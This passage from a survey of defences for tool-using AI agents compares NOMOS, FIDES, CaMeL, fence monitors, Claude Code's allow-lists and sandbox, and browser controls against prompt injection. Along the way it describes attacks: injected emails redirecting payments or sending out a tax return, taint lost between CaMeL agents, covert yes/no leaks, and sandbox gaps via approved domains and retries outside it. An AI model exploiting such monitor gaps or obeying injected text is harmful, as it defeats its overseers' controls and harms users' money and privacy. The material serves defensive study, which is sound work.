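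NOMOS stopped these attacks with a rule that allows payments only to accounts the user has named or paid before. But in the task with the bill file, the electricity company's account number appeared only in the file, so NOMOS blocked the legitimate payment too. In 8 of 288 attack cases, the rule also let the agent send a payment the attacker had asked for, because it went to somebody the user had paid before.

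ToolFence's derived arguments would allow a payment to the account in the bill and refuse a payment to the account in the email. This is closer to what the user meant, but only because the model that wrote the permission identified the file as the right source.

Protection and useful work conflicted more sharply in AgentDojo's Slack environment, where Yu and colleagues corrected a NOMOS rule that had been checking an argument the Slack tools did not have. The corrected rule blocked the agent from acting on anything the user had not named. Successful attacks fell from 15 out of 105 to none, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Much of the legitimate work involved people and pages that the agent could find only by reading messages.

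### What happens when rules are missing

Even a good set of rules may be incomplete. In the shop, 21 of the 40 remaining violations broke two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated such gaps by removing rules at random from their strictest monitor, assuming that the model obeyed every planted instruction. They scored each episode from 0 to 10 by the worst action the monitor let through. Writing a file scored 3, for example, and sending confidential data to an outsider scored 10.

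| Chance that each rule is present | Average harm |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 1.62 |
| 60% | 3.21 |
| 40% | 5.32 |
| 20% | 7.60 |
| 0% | 10.00 |

The researchers assumed the score for each action, so the trend matters more than the exact numbers. With a fifth of the rules missing, the average harm is more than double the 0.69 that permitted actions cause even when the set of rules is complete.

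In this simulation, a missing rule lets the harmful call through. Progent and ToolFence refuse any call that no rule permits, so a missing rule stops legitimate work. NOMOS has rules that require something, such as the customer's confirmation, and rules that forbid something. When a fact that a rule needs is missing, the first kind blocks the call and the second lets it pass. The compiler therefore turns clauses about confirmation and authorisation into requirements where possible. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning about allow-lists, since users soon report a wrongly blocked payment.

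## Whether a check must know what the agent has read

Suppose the owner of the bill-paying assistant keeps a tax return on the same computer and often asks the assistant to email documents to people. The policy so far permits read_file, read_email and send_email for this reason. The user asks for a summary of new messages. One of them, from an attacker, contains an instruction to open the tax return and send it to an outside address, and the assistant follows it. The policy permits each of the three calls, but together they send the tax return to a stranger.

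A check that looks at one call at a time cannot tell an attack from honest work. Suppose a stranger's text gets an assistant to send the user's tax return to the attacker, and the next day the user asks it to send the same return to a new accountant. Both calls send the same file to an unfamiliar address, so the check must allow both or refuse both. To refuse only the first, it needs a record of the session, including whether the assistant had read a stranger's text before it proposed the call.

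Attacks of this kind still worked against models from early 2026. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested the agent OpenClaw on a real virtual machine with a small cryptocurrency wallet and test accounts for email and chat. One of the attacker's five goals was to send out a summary of the user's inbox. Across five models, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, between 10.7% and 29.6% of all attacks succeeded. In the paper's formal description of a defended agent, the monitor's decision depends on the whole context as well as the proposed call.

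Designs differ in how much information they use about what the agent has read. Some only restrict which powers an agent may combine, while others track the source of every value.

### Rules about which powers to combine

Two rules of thumb need very little record-keeping. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) gives a similar list.

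| Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two | In the bill example |
|---|---|---|
| "Exposure to untrusted content" | A: the agent can "process untrustworthy inputs" | read_email |
| "Access to your private data" | B: the agent has "access to sensitive systems or private data" | read_file, the bank account |
| A way to "externally communicate" that an attacker could use to steal the data | C: the agent can "change state or communicate externally" | send_email, get_webpage, send_money |

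Willison advises people who combine tools from different suppliers never to give one agent all three powers. Meta's rule allows an agent no more than two of the three properties it lists within a session, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. A new session starts with an empty context. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent should not work autonomously. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must have another reliable way to validate them.

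The main difference is in the last row. An attacker who redirects the electricity payment steals money but no data, so the trifecta does not cover the attack, but the Rule of Two does because a payment changes state. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's version for this reason. Meta adapted the name from a 2019 guideline for the Chromium browser, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Chromium Docs*. Under that guideline, code may combine at most two of these three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

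Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam with a hidden instruction to collect the user's private messages and forward them. A developer can remove any one of the three properties:

- Without A, the assistant reads only emails from trusted senders, so the spam never enters its context.
- Without B, it has no access to private data, for example because it runs in a test environment, so it has nothing worth stealing.
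- Without C, it can send new emails only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

The version without C shows that a monitor sometimes does not need a record of what the agent has read. If every possible recipient is trustworthy, checking the recipient is enough to stop this theft. But such an assistant could not email the tax return to a new accountant unless somebody approved the message first.

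One connection can give an agent all three powers, so counting tools is not enough to apply either rule. Willison's example is GitHub's official server for agents. An agent using it could read public issues, which anyone can write, then read private code repositories and publish their contents in a pull request.

The Rule of Two also depends on what a developer considers sensitive. Meta says the rule is meant to avoid the most severe consequences of prompt injection but does not prevent lesser ones, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. Some useful agents need all three properties and work in the background, where asking a person would defeat the purpose.

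Meta lets an agent change configuration during a session. For example, it could start by browsing the internet without access to anything private, then permanently lose the ability to communicate when it starts using internal systems. To enforce this, the monitor must track which stage the session has reached.

### Withdrawing tools after an untrusted read

A *fence* turns that idea into a rule for each session. The monitor keeps one mark, called *taint*, which is off at the start. When a tool returns text from a stranger, the monitor switches the mark on and from then on blocks every call to a fenced tool, such as send_email, send_money or get_webpage.

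This stops the theft of the tax return. The mark switches on when the assistant reads the attacker's email, and the monitor then blocks send_email. If the user starts a new session the next day and asks the assistant to send the return to an accountant, the mark is off and the message goes out. The monitor doesn't have to detect whether an email contains an instruction or whether the model has followed it.

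A fence works badly for paying the bill. If the monitor treats the bill file as trusted, the assistant can read the bill and pay it. But if the assistant first checks the mailbox for messages from the electricity company, as it did in the original example, the monitor refuses the payment even when every message is genuine. If the monitor treats the bill as untrusted, the assistant can never pay the bill after reading it.

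The mark has to cover the whole session because nobody can reliably tell which texts in a model's context influenced its next output. A more precise check therefore requires keeping the untrusted text out of that context.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives each piece of data its own two labels. One label records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. FIDES can also hide untrusted text from the model that chooses the agent's actions.

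When the software combines two values, the result is untrusted if either value was untrusted. Only people who may read both values may read the result. For example, if the user and the accountant may read the tax return, and the user and a plumber may read an email, only the user may read a summary of both.

The monitor can then apply two checks to a call:

- The *trust check* allows a call with side effects only if the decision to make it and all of its arguments come from trusted data.
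- The *secrecy check* allows a call that sends data only if every recipient may read that data. If *R* is the set of recipients and *S* the set of permitted readers, *R* must be a subset of *S*.

The secrecy check would keep the tax return from the attacker, who is not one of its permitted readers. That check alone would not stop an injected instruction from deleting files or sending the attacker something harmless.

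FIDES stores untrusted text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The model can use the name as an argument in a later call, and ordinary code replaces the name with the content and its labels before the monitor checks the call. If every email went straight into the model's context instead, the labels would work much like a fence.

When the agent needs a fact from the hidden text, the planning model can ask a *quarantined model*, which reads the text but has no tools. The answer goes into another variable and keeps the untrusted label. This follows the *dual LLM pattern* that Willison proposed in 2023. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), it keeps untrusted data from tainting the planning model's context. FIDES also lets the planning model open a variable and read the text itself, but the model's context then becomes untrusted.

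With the labels that Costa and colleagues used in their tests, the bill payment would go like this:

1. The user's request is trusted, so the context starts as trusted.
2. The planning model calls read_file. The bill goes into a variable with the untrusted label, because an attacker could have altered it.
3. The model calls read_email. The messages, including the attacker's, also go into variables.
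4. The model asks the quarantined model for the account number and the amount in the bill. Each answer goes into its own untrusted variable.
5. The model calls send_money with those two variables. It decided to pay because of the user's request, so the call is trusted, but its arguments are not.

The full trust check refuses this payment. For their tests, Costa and colleagues gave send_money a looser check, which ignores the labels on the arguments and considers only the decision to make the call. The two versions would treat the bill as follows:

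| What happens before the payment | Full trust check | Looser check |
|---|---|---|
| The account number comes from a genuine bill | Refused | The electricity company receives the money |
| The account number comes from a bill the attacker altered | Refused | The attacker receives the money |
| The quarantined model takes the account number from the attacker's email | Refused | The attacker receives the money |
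| The planning model opens the attacker's email and then proposes a payment | Refused | Refused |

The looser check protects the agent's choice of action but not the values it acts on. A developer could set different conditions for different arguments. Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in its body. That condition does not help with the bill, because the recipient comes from the file.

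Somebody could label the bill as trusted because the user named it. The payment would then pass the full check, but so would a payment based on an altered bill. The guarantee therefore depends on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues consider labelling the least examined part of such systems and point out that the deployed form of FIDES treats data that someone forgot to label as trusted. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, it should count as untrusted.

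Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. They counted 152 genuine attack successes against an undefended agent running GPT-4o and none when the monitor applied its checks. With the checks switched off, FIDES still hid text in variables, but 21 attacks succeeded because the planning model could open those variables. The attack text was fixed in advance and ordered the agent to make particular calls, so the result is weaker evidence about attackers who quietly replace one account number with another.

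The checks reduced the number of tasks that the agent could finish. The table gives task completion without an attack.

| Environment | No defence, GPT-4o | Checks without hidden text, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

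The version without hidden text comes close to a fence, since the first untrusted read taints everything that follows. It stopped the attacks, but the agent could complete only a fifth of the Slack tasks. Hiding the text in variables more than doubled that share. The travel tasks are an exception because many of them use tools that may run in an untrusted context, provided no private data reaches the wrong person. On those tasks, GPT-4o's mistakes in handling variables outweighed the benefit of using them, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 made up most of the difference.

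A better model cannot recover all the lost tasks. In about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks, the right sequence of calls depends on what the agent reads. For example, a user may ask the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The planning model has to open the file, and it can then no longer schedule a payment. Costa and colleagues regard most of these refusals as correct, because an attacker who could edit the file could otherwise control the agent.

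Costa and colleagues propose a limited exception. The planning model can send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting, and software restricts the answer to "yes" or "no". An attacker may still cause a wrong answer, but neither word can contain a new instruction, so a policy could let the agent continue. They did not use this feature in their AgentDojo tests.

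### A program written before the agent reads anything

CaMeL fixes the agent's plan before any untrusted text arrives. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends the system, describes its parts. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model without tools extracts information from outside text. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program, calls the tools and keeps a tag on every value.

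For the bill, the planning model might write:

```
bill = read_file("bill-december.txt")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Which account should be paid?", bill)
amount = ask_quarantined_model("How much is due?", bill)
send_money(account, amount)
```

Each tag lists the sources of a value and the people who may read it. The file's name comes from the user. The content of the variable bill comes from the file, and so do the account and the amount, even though they passed through the quarantined model. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an address taken from an untrusted email stays labeled untrusted wherever the program uses it.

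When the interpreter reaches send_money, it runs that tool's policy, a short Python function that receives the arguments with their tags and allows or denies the call. In this program, the attacker's email has no effect because no line reads the mailbox.

If the user had also asked the assistant to check for messages from the electricity company, the program would contain a line that reads emails. The quarantined model might then return the attacker's account number. The model could not add a second payment or send the tax return, because the program would have no line for either. But the program would pass that number to send_money, and only the policy could stop the payment.

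The tags give the policy the information it needs, but someone still has to choose the rule. A policy could, like ToolFence, accept a recipient only from the file the user named. Nikolaou and colleagues give a stricter sample rule, which forbids send_money whenever the recipient or the amount is tainted. Under that rule, the interpreter would refuse even the legitimate payment in the program above. Whoever writes a CaMeL policy therefore has to make the same choice about the bill as with FIDES.

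CaMeLoT adds a check before the program runs. It turns the program into a diagram of every path it could take, and a standard verification tool searches for a path that breaks the policy. If the tool finds one, the planning model receives that path and can rewrite the program before it sends any email or moves any money. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when the program reached the forbidden call.

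In 2025, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's model o3, compared with 84% for the same model without a defence, according to Narisetty and colleagues. No attack within its threat model succeeded. The share of tasks CaMeL completes depends heavily on the set-up. In an adapted re-run for *SecureClaw* (2026), it again stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

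CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The attack went as follows:

1. A database agent retrieved the applicants' records, which contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.
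2. The coordinating agent received the records as untrusted data and had its quarantined model summarise them.
3. The coordinating agent put the summary into a written request to a notification agent.
4. The notification agent treated the request as its user's instruction. Its planning model therefore read the planted text and wrote a program that sent both the Slack message and the email.

The untrusted tag disappeared when the coordinating agent turned a value into part of a request, even though no agent broke its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, with the tags attached.

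On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, attack success was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with the tags preserved between agents. CaMeL ran without any policies on arguments, so these figures measure only whether attackers could change the agents' plans. The small difference between 0.2% and 0.0% understates the weakness of using separate CaMeLs, because the benchmark's attacks rarely succeeded but an attacker who knew that tags were lost between agents could exploit that.

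A program can also reveal a secret without sending it, and tags don't prevent this. Suppose a program asks the quarantined model a question about an email and the user's private notes, then replies "1" for yes and "0" for no. Both replies are constants from the program, so their tags allow anyone to read them. An attacker's email could tell the quarantined model to answer yes only if the notes mention an illness. The reply would then reveal whether they do. Dongol (2026) proves in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that an agent of this type leaks even though every message passes the tag check.

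To close this gap, CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags values with the conditions under which the program produced them, but Dongol has not yet analysed this mode. Costa and colleagues accept the same limitation in FIDES. Blocking every such leak would mean forbidding almost all outgoing messages once the agent had read anything private.

### What a fence provably stops

Dongol's main result, from November 2026, is a mathematical proof that the much simpler fence prevents a certain kind of leak whatever the attacker writes. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a formal argument, checked the proof.

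The proof first requires a definition of "leak" that doesn't rule out useful agents. Suppose Alice wants her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker can then get the calendar by requesting a meeting, so a definition that counted every disclosure as a leak would rule out an assistant that works as intended.

Dongol therefore compares the real agent with a hypothetical *reference agent*. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is *relatively secure* if injecting instructions lets an attacker learn only what they could also have learned from the reference agent.

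Dongol defines a leak by comparing two runs in which the attacker sends the same text but the user's private data differs. If the attacker receives different messages in the two runs, the agent has leaked the difference. Relative security requires that, for every such leak, some text would make the reference agent leak the difference between the same two versions of the data.

Alice's assistant can obey an order in an email to send her calendar and still be relatively secure, because a genuine meeting request would have had the same effect. The assistant is insecure if an email makes it add a password reset code to its reply, because the reference agent never sends the code, whatever email it receives.

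If a reference agent tells an attacker whether a guess at a secret is right, the definition would count an injected instruction that reveals the whole secret as harmless. Each of the reference agent's answers reveals little, but for any two possible secrets, some guess would get different answers. Dongol has a stricter version of the definition that excludes this case, and the fence satisfies that version.

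The *fence theorem* guarantees relative security for every plan if these conditions hold:

- At the first untrusted read, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call.
- The monitor never restores those tools.
- Each injection is a single tool call.
- The model obeys injected instructions on a schedule fixed in advance. The content of an injected call may depend on the user's secrets, but its timing may not depend on them or on the monitor's answers.

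The attacker in the theorem can read the content and order of the messages that leave the agent, but cannot observe their exact timing or the monitor's refusals. The theorem also requires every tool call and untrusted read to pass through the monitor.

The proof compares the real agent with the reference agent step by step. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no injected instruction to obey, so the two agents act alike. After that, whenever the real agent attempts an injected call, the monitor refuses it without any visible effect while the reference agent waits, and both then continue with the same next step of the plan. The attacker therefore receives the same messages from both agents, whatever the injected text says.

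The timing of the fence matters. Dongol works through three versions in which the plan itself tells the monitor when to withdraw the tool for sending messages. If the tax return is the secret, they run as follows:

| Version | First step | Second step | Third step | What an injected message can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Read the attacker's email | Read the tax return | Withdraw send_email | The tax return and anything already in memory |
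| Middle fence | Read the attacker's email | Withdraw send_email | Read the tax return | Anything already in memory |
| Early fence | Withdraw send_email | Read the attacker's email | Read the tax return | Nothing |

With the late fence, the assistant can send the tax return between reading it and losing the tool. The middle fence protects the tax return, but the assistant may still have private data from earlier work, such as the user's bank details, and an injected instruction can make it send those before it loses the tool. Only the early fence ensures that the assistant never has both the attacker's text and a way to send messages.

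Meta suggests that an agent browse first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This is the same order as the middle fence, and it is safe only if the agent has nothing private at the start. A developer would have to check the user's prompt and any stored memory as well as the agent's access to files.

An assistant that handles one email after another must eventually get its tools back. Dongol shows that restoring them in the same context leads to a leak, because the model may still obey an instruction in an earlier email. To be safe, the tools should be restored only in a fresh session that clears everything the model has kept from untrusted text. To reply within the same session, the assistant would need another safeguard, such as having a person approve the exact message.

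Some attacks don't meet the condition that each injection is a single call. If an injected instruction can run a small program inside the agent, the program might replace a value that the plan will later send. The attacker then receives the secret in a legitimate message, and the agent makes no forbidden call. Dongol proves that a fence still works if the injected program runs in a sandbox that discards its changes.

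The theorem also does not cover *hijacking*, in which an injected instruction makes the agent do something harmful without revealing private data, such as redirecting the electricity payment. A fence that includes send_money would block an injected payment, but an agent could satisfy relative security and still lose the user's money, because the definition measures only what the attacker learns.

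The theorem also doesn't cover agents without a fixed plan. In the ordinary agent loop, the model chooses each call after reading the last result, so a reference agent has no plan to follow. This excludes the bill-paying assistant in its original form and most agents now in use. The theorem applies to systems that plan first, as CaMeL does.

Relative security also doesn't measure lost usefulness. Dongol points out that even a monitor that refuses every call is relatively secure. If a task requires the agent to read an email and then reply, a fence on send_email makes the task impossible. The reference agent works under the same fence and cannot reply either, so the comparison shows no difference.

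## Shells, browsers and other general-purpose tools

Before a monitor can withdraw or check a dangerous tool, somebody has to know what the tool does. This is easy for send_money, which has one purpose and takes a recipient and an amount. But many agents work through a *shell*, a program that carries out typed commands, or through a web browser, and either could replace most of the bill-paying assistant's tools. A shell tool called run_command takes the text of a command, which might print the bill, delete it or send it to a stranger. A browser tool called click takes a position on the screen, which might hold a link to the next page or a button that confirms a payment.

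A tool list can only grant or withhold a general-purpose tool, such as a shell or browser, as a whole, and the arguments in a call to one give a rule little to check. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that policy rules about clicks and keystrokes are brittle, while rules about the user's goals may refer to things that code can't find in the call.

### What the text of a command reveals

Coding agents often use command allow-lists. In Claude Code, a user can permit every command that begins with certain words, such as those used to run a project's tests. According to Anthropic's documentation, these rules match the text of the command. That text may reveal little about what the command will do, even in everyday tasks.

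A permitted program can start other programs. Developers often use a *runner*, which sets up the right software for a project and then runs the command written after it. A rule that permits the runner followed by any text therefore permits every program the runner can start. Anthropic advises users to include both the runner and the command it runs in the rule.

One line can also contain several commands. An agent tidying a folder may write one line that lists the files, moves some and deletes the rest. A check on only the first few words would treat this as a harmless listing. Claude Code splits the line into separate commands and runs it without asking the user only if every command is permitted.

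A script is harder to check. An agent that has to rename 500 photos will probably write a short script in one call and run it in the next. The second call contains only the script's name, and would look the same if the script deleted the photos. Claude Code has rules about which files Claude may read or edit, but they cover its own file tools and certain familiar commands, not files that a script opens itself.

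Claude Code parses commands carefully to narrow these gaps. It looks past certain programs that wrap another command, and it checks which file a command's output will go to. It asks the user about any command longer than 10,000 characters, because it cannot parse one that long. These checks resemble the growing list of conditions that Hardy counted at Tymshare, and no list of this kind can be complete. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether running it will, for example, delete a file.

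When the parser fails to recognise a command, the consequence depends on whether the rule permits or forbids commands. In Anthropic's example, a rule meant to permit downloads only from GitHub does not match if the command puts an option before the address or uses an encrypted connection, so the user is asked about a download the rule was meant to permit. If a rule forbids a command, the same kind of mismatch lets the command past that rule. Anthropic therefore warns that such a rule covers the form of the command Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

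### What users allow in practice

An allow-list also depends on the person who maintains it. In August 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people had set up Claude Code by June:

| Setting or habit | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrote at least one rule that allows shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Allowed any shell command | 5% |
| Allowed an interpreter to run any program | Another 43% |
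| Had turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
| Started with permission checks bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions |

An *interpreter* is a program that runs code written in a language such as Python. A rule that allows the Python interpreter with any arguments allows any Python program, which can open files, start other programs and connect to the internet. Anthropic therefore treats such rules as essentially equivalent to allowing every command.

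If the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, they make up 48 of the 49.5 percentage points, so about 97% of the people who had written a rule had allowed practically everything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Users notice when an allow-list wrongly blocks something, as Saltzer and Schroeder expected. But here the person who is interrupted can also change the rule, and the quickest way to stop the interruptions is to allow everything. A rule that is too broad interrupts nobody, so users have less reason to correct it. Hand-maintained rules are therefore likely to widen over time, even if each change seems reasonable. Claude Code warns at startup about one kind of overly broad rule, in which a wildcard comes before the word that determines what the program does.

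The figures do not show how many of these users were at risk. Anthropic tells people to bypass the checks only inside an isolated container or virtual machine, and some of the 25% of sessions may have been isolated. Anthropic published the figures to support making auto mode the default. The figures describe developers who manage their own settings, and a company's security team might maintain a narrower list.

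Auto mode suspends the broadest rules so that its model judge can review the commands. But Claude Code identifies those rules from its own list, and Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

### Checking effects in the operating system

A program has to request access from the operating system to open a file or contact a website, whatever command started it and however it was written. A sandbox checks these requests, so nobody has to predict a program's behaviour from its name.

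Claude Code includes a sandbox for shell commands on macOS and Linux, and Anthropic's documentation describes three kinds of limit:

- *File boundaries.* By default, a command can write only to the project's directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user adds. It can read almost the whole computer unless the user blocks particular locations.
- *A network allow-list.* A command has no direct route to the internet. It must go through a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that compares the name of each destination with a list of approved domains. The list starts empty.
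- *Credential protection.* The user can hide passwords and access tokens from commands, or replace them with worthless placeholders. The proxy then inserts the real value when a request goes to an approved site.

Suppose an injected instruction makes the bill-paying assistant write and run a script that uploads the user's tax return:

1. The operating system starts the script inside the sandbox. Any program that the script starts is under the same limits.
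2. The script opens the tax return. The default settings allow this.
3. The script tries to contact the attacker's server and has to ask the proxy.
4. The server is not on the list. Depending on the settings, the proxy refuses the connection or waits for a decision from the user or auto mode's judge.

Anthropic describes the boundary as holding "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests", a protection that a command allow-list cannot provide.

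According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the file and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's private keys, and without file limits it could tamper with other programs on the computer and use them to reach the network. The sandbox therefore also blocks writes to Claude Code's own settings and to files that run automatically when a shell opens, even in directories where the agent may otherwise write. This helps meet Anderson's condition that a monitor must be tamperproof.

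His condition that the monitor must always be invoked is harder to meet. The sandbox is off by default. If it cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has chosen a stricter setting. Claude's own file tools run outside it, and so do local MCP tool servers.

Commands can also leave the sandbox. If a command fails inside it, Claude may propose running the command again outside, and in manual mode the user normally decides whether to allow it. But if an allow rule matches the command, the retry needs no further approval. A user who has allowed every Python program has therefore also approved running any of them outside the sandbox, unless auto mode suspends the rule. One setting disables these retries, and a company can enforce it for all its employees.

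#### What the sandbox still permits

An approved destination can receive anything the agent can read. If the user approves github.com so that the assistant can download software, the script could publish the tax return there. Anthropic warns in its guide to secure deployment that the agent "can send data to any allowed domain". By default, the proxy also relies on the destination name the program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so a malicious program may be able to disguise where it is sending data. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check more, but the user has to set it up.

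Keeping a credential outside the sandbox stops a script from stealing it but not from misusing it. A script that holds only a placeholder for the user's GitHub token can still send GitHub a request. The proxy adds the real token, and GitHub does whatever that token permits. This makes the proxy another confused deputy unless it also checks what each request would do. There is no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the files that contain them stay readable unless the user specifies which credentials to protect.

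The agent can also damage the project it is working on, because it needs write access to the project's files. If it adds harmful code, the user may later run that code outside the sandbox.

Anthropic's description of the protection has become more cautious. Its *Beyond permission prompts* said that sandboxing ensures "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". Anthropic now warns that any approach with outgoing network access "can still leak data the agent can read".

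Tighter settings reduce these risks but require more upkeep. Most database programs cannot connect from inside the sandbox, and Docker, a widely used container program, does not work there. Users can exempt such programs, but the programs then run with the user's full access. The exemptions are also another list to maintain, with the same temptation to make it too broad.

### Different limits for each call

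A fixed sandbox applies the same limits whatever the user asks for. For example, a developer might ask an agent to copy a settings file into a project and later to publish the project on GitHub. Publishing it is harmless if the file contains only display options, but leaks a secret if the file contains a password. A fixed sandbox has to allow the upload in both cases or block it in both.

A tool written by a stranger may do things that its description leaves out. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool described as writing text to a file, whose code also reports each use to an outside server. Anyone who based a policy on the description would unknowingly permit that transmission.

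Their design determines a tool's effects from its code and then limits those effects separately for each call:

1. The tool's developer runs an analysis program that follows every path through the code. It produces a *synopsis*, a list of the kinds of effect the tool can have, such as writing files or sending data over the network.
2. The developer wraps each of these operations in a small sandbox that accepts limits from outside. The analysis verifies that no operation lacks a sandbox and that the tool's code cannot change the limits.
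3. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code on the user's side compares the synopsis with the policy for the current task. It refuses the call if the tool has an unprotected effect that the policy does not allow.
4. If the call may go ahead, the user's software sends the limits along with it, for example "write only in this project's folder".
5. The small sandboxes check the actual file or destination when the tool tries to use it.

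The analysis cannot determine which file a future call will name, so sandboxes are needed as well. The analysis is still necessary because the developer might leave out a sandbox. If the tool runs on somebody else's server, a full system would also need proof that the server is running the analysed code.

Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three recorded scenarios, including the one with the settings file. Each scenario had a version in which the tools did what the user wanted and a version with a harmful effect.

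| Protection | Wanted versions allowed, out of 3 | Harmful versions blocked, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| One fixed sandbox around all tools | 2 | 1 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 | 3 |
| Code analysis with a sandbox for each operation | 3 | 3 |

In the upload scenario, the combined design could either cut off the network for that one call or hide the settings file from the call. Hiding the file would still let the agent publish the rest of the project.

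The results show that code can enforce a different policy for each call, but six recorded sessions are little evidence of how often the system would fail. The system was also given the correct policy, which in the upload scenario already took into account whether the settings file contained a secret. Adam and colleagues leave people or systems such as Conseca to write the policies, so their design still depends on the difficult task of working out what the user wants.

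The prototype works only for tools written in Rust. Python and JavaScript are harder to analyse reliably, and a cautious analysis of them would reject more harmless tools. The prototype also cannot analyse the shell commands that a tool calls. It runs them on a temporary view of the file system and checks their changes at the end.

Like Claude Code's sandbox, the prototype filters network traffic by domain. If a policy permits a social media site, an agent can both read and write posts there, and its posts could include private data from its context.

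### Limiting where a browser agent may act

A browser agent often works while the user is logged in to email, shops and a bank, and an instruction injected on one site can send the agent to another. Forbidding the agent to open a particular address does not reliably prevent this. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent could reach a blocked site through a search engine.

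Google's Chrome browser limits which sites its agent can use. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes *Agent Origin Sets*, two lists of sites that Chrome keeps for each session. The agent may read sites on either list, but may click and type only on those in the second. Under the full design, content from any other site never reaches the model, even when it appears in a frame on a permitted page.

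The agent cannot add a site to the lists by itself. A separate component, which receives no web content, decides whether the site is relevant to the user's task. For new pages, this component is a model, so in Chrome a model judges which sites belong on the lists and the browser enforces them. A fixed check also allows model-written addresses only if they are known and public, because an address can carry private data.

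For the bill-paying assistant, the mailbox could be read-only and the bank's site writable. The attacker's email could then no longer make the assistant post the user's messages on an unrelated forum, but it could still make the assistant pay the wrong account, because the assistant has to act on the bank's site. Data can also flow from any readable site to any writable one. Chrome's first version was looser than the full design because it tracked only the sites the agent could act on.

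CELLMATE makes finer distinctions within a site. It checks the browser's requests to the site instead of the agent's clicks, because an action that changes something on the site normally triggers a request, whatever the agent clicked. Meng and colleagues propose that each site publish an *agent sitemap*, which lists its requests and what they mean. For a shop, one request might mean "view the cart" and another "place an order". The sitemap can also specify where to find a value such as the total price.

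A rule can then permit one order of up to $50. Without the limit on the number of orders, the agent could place two orders of $49. The site or another trusted party writes the available rules in advance. A model chooses the ones that fit the user's request before the agent reads any pages, and the user confirms the choice. In tests with three models, each chose exactly the right rules for at least 94% of the tasks in every category. On 32 shopping tasks that also needed a value such as a price limit, the models got both the rules and the value right in 81% to 97% of cases.

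To test CELLMATE's enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed the attacker already controlled the agent. The user's tasks were to comment on or upvote an issue on GitLab, a site for sharing code. Twelve scripts then attempted other actions, such as deleting a project or giving the attacker access to it. CELLMATE blocked all twelve. Every attack needed an action that the rules forbade, so the result confirms that the enforcement works but does not measure how many real attacks it would stop. In a separate test, CELLMATE made pages load 7% to 15% more slowly.

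The design also depends on websites cooperating. Meng and colleagues wrote the GitLab sitemap's 51 entries by hand. If a sitemap leaves out an action or describes one wrongly, the agent may be no better protected than before. CELLMATE also doesn't check messages sent over WebSockets, continuous connections that many sites use for live updates.

With a good sitemap, code can check the recipient and amount when an agent clicks the bank's payment button, much as it can for a call to send_money. The monitor still has to determine which account the user meant. On GitLab, an agent with permission to comment can still post a phishing link or the user's private data, because CELLMATE does not examine what a permitted comment contains.

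## Harm done through permitted actions

An attacker may not need a forbidden action, so every fixed check on tool calls has the same problem that CELLMATE has with permitted comments. Narisetty and colleagues leave open whether an adaptive attack can succeed using only authorised actions.

Even a correct policy can leave four kinds of harm:

| Kind of harm | Example | Why the monitor does not stop it |
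|---|---|---|
| A false statement in a permitted report | An agent writes that the pressure in a machine is normal when it is not | The agent may write the report |
| A harmful link in a permitted email | An agent answers a colleague and adds a link to a fake login page | The recipient is approved, and no rule covers the meaning of the text |
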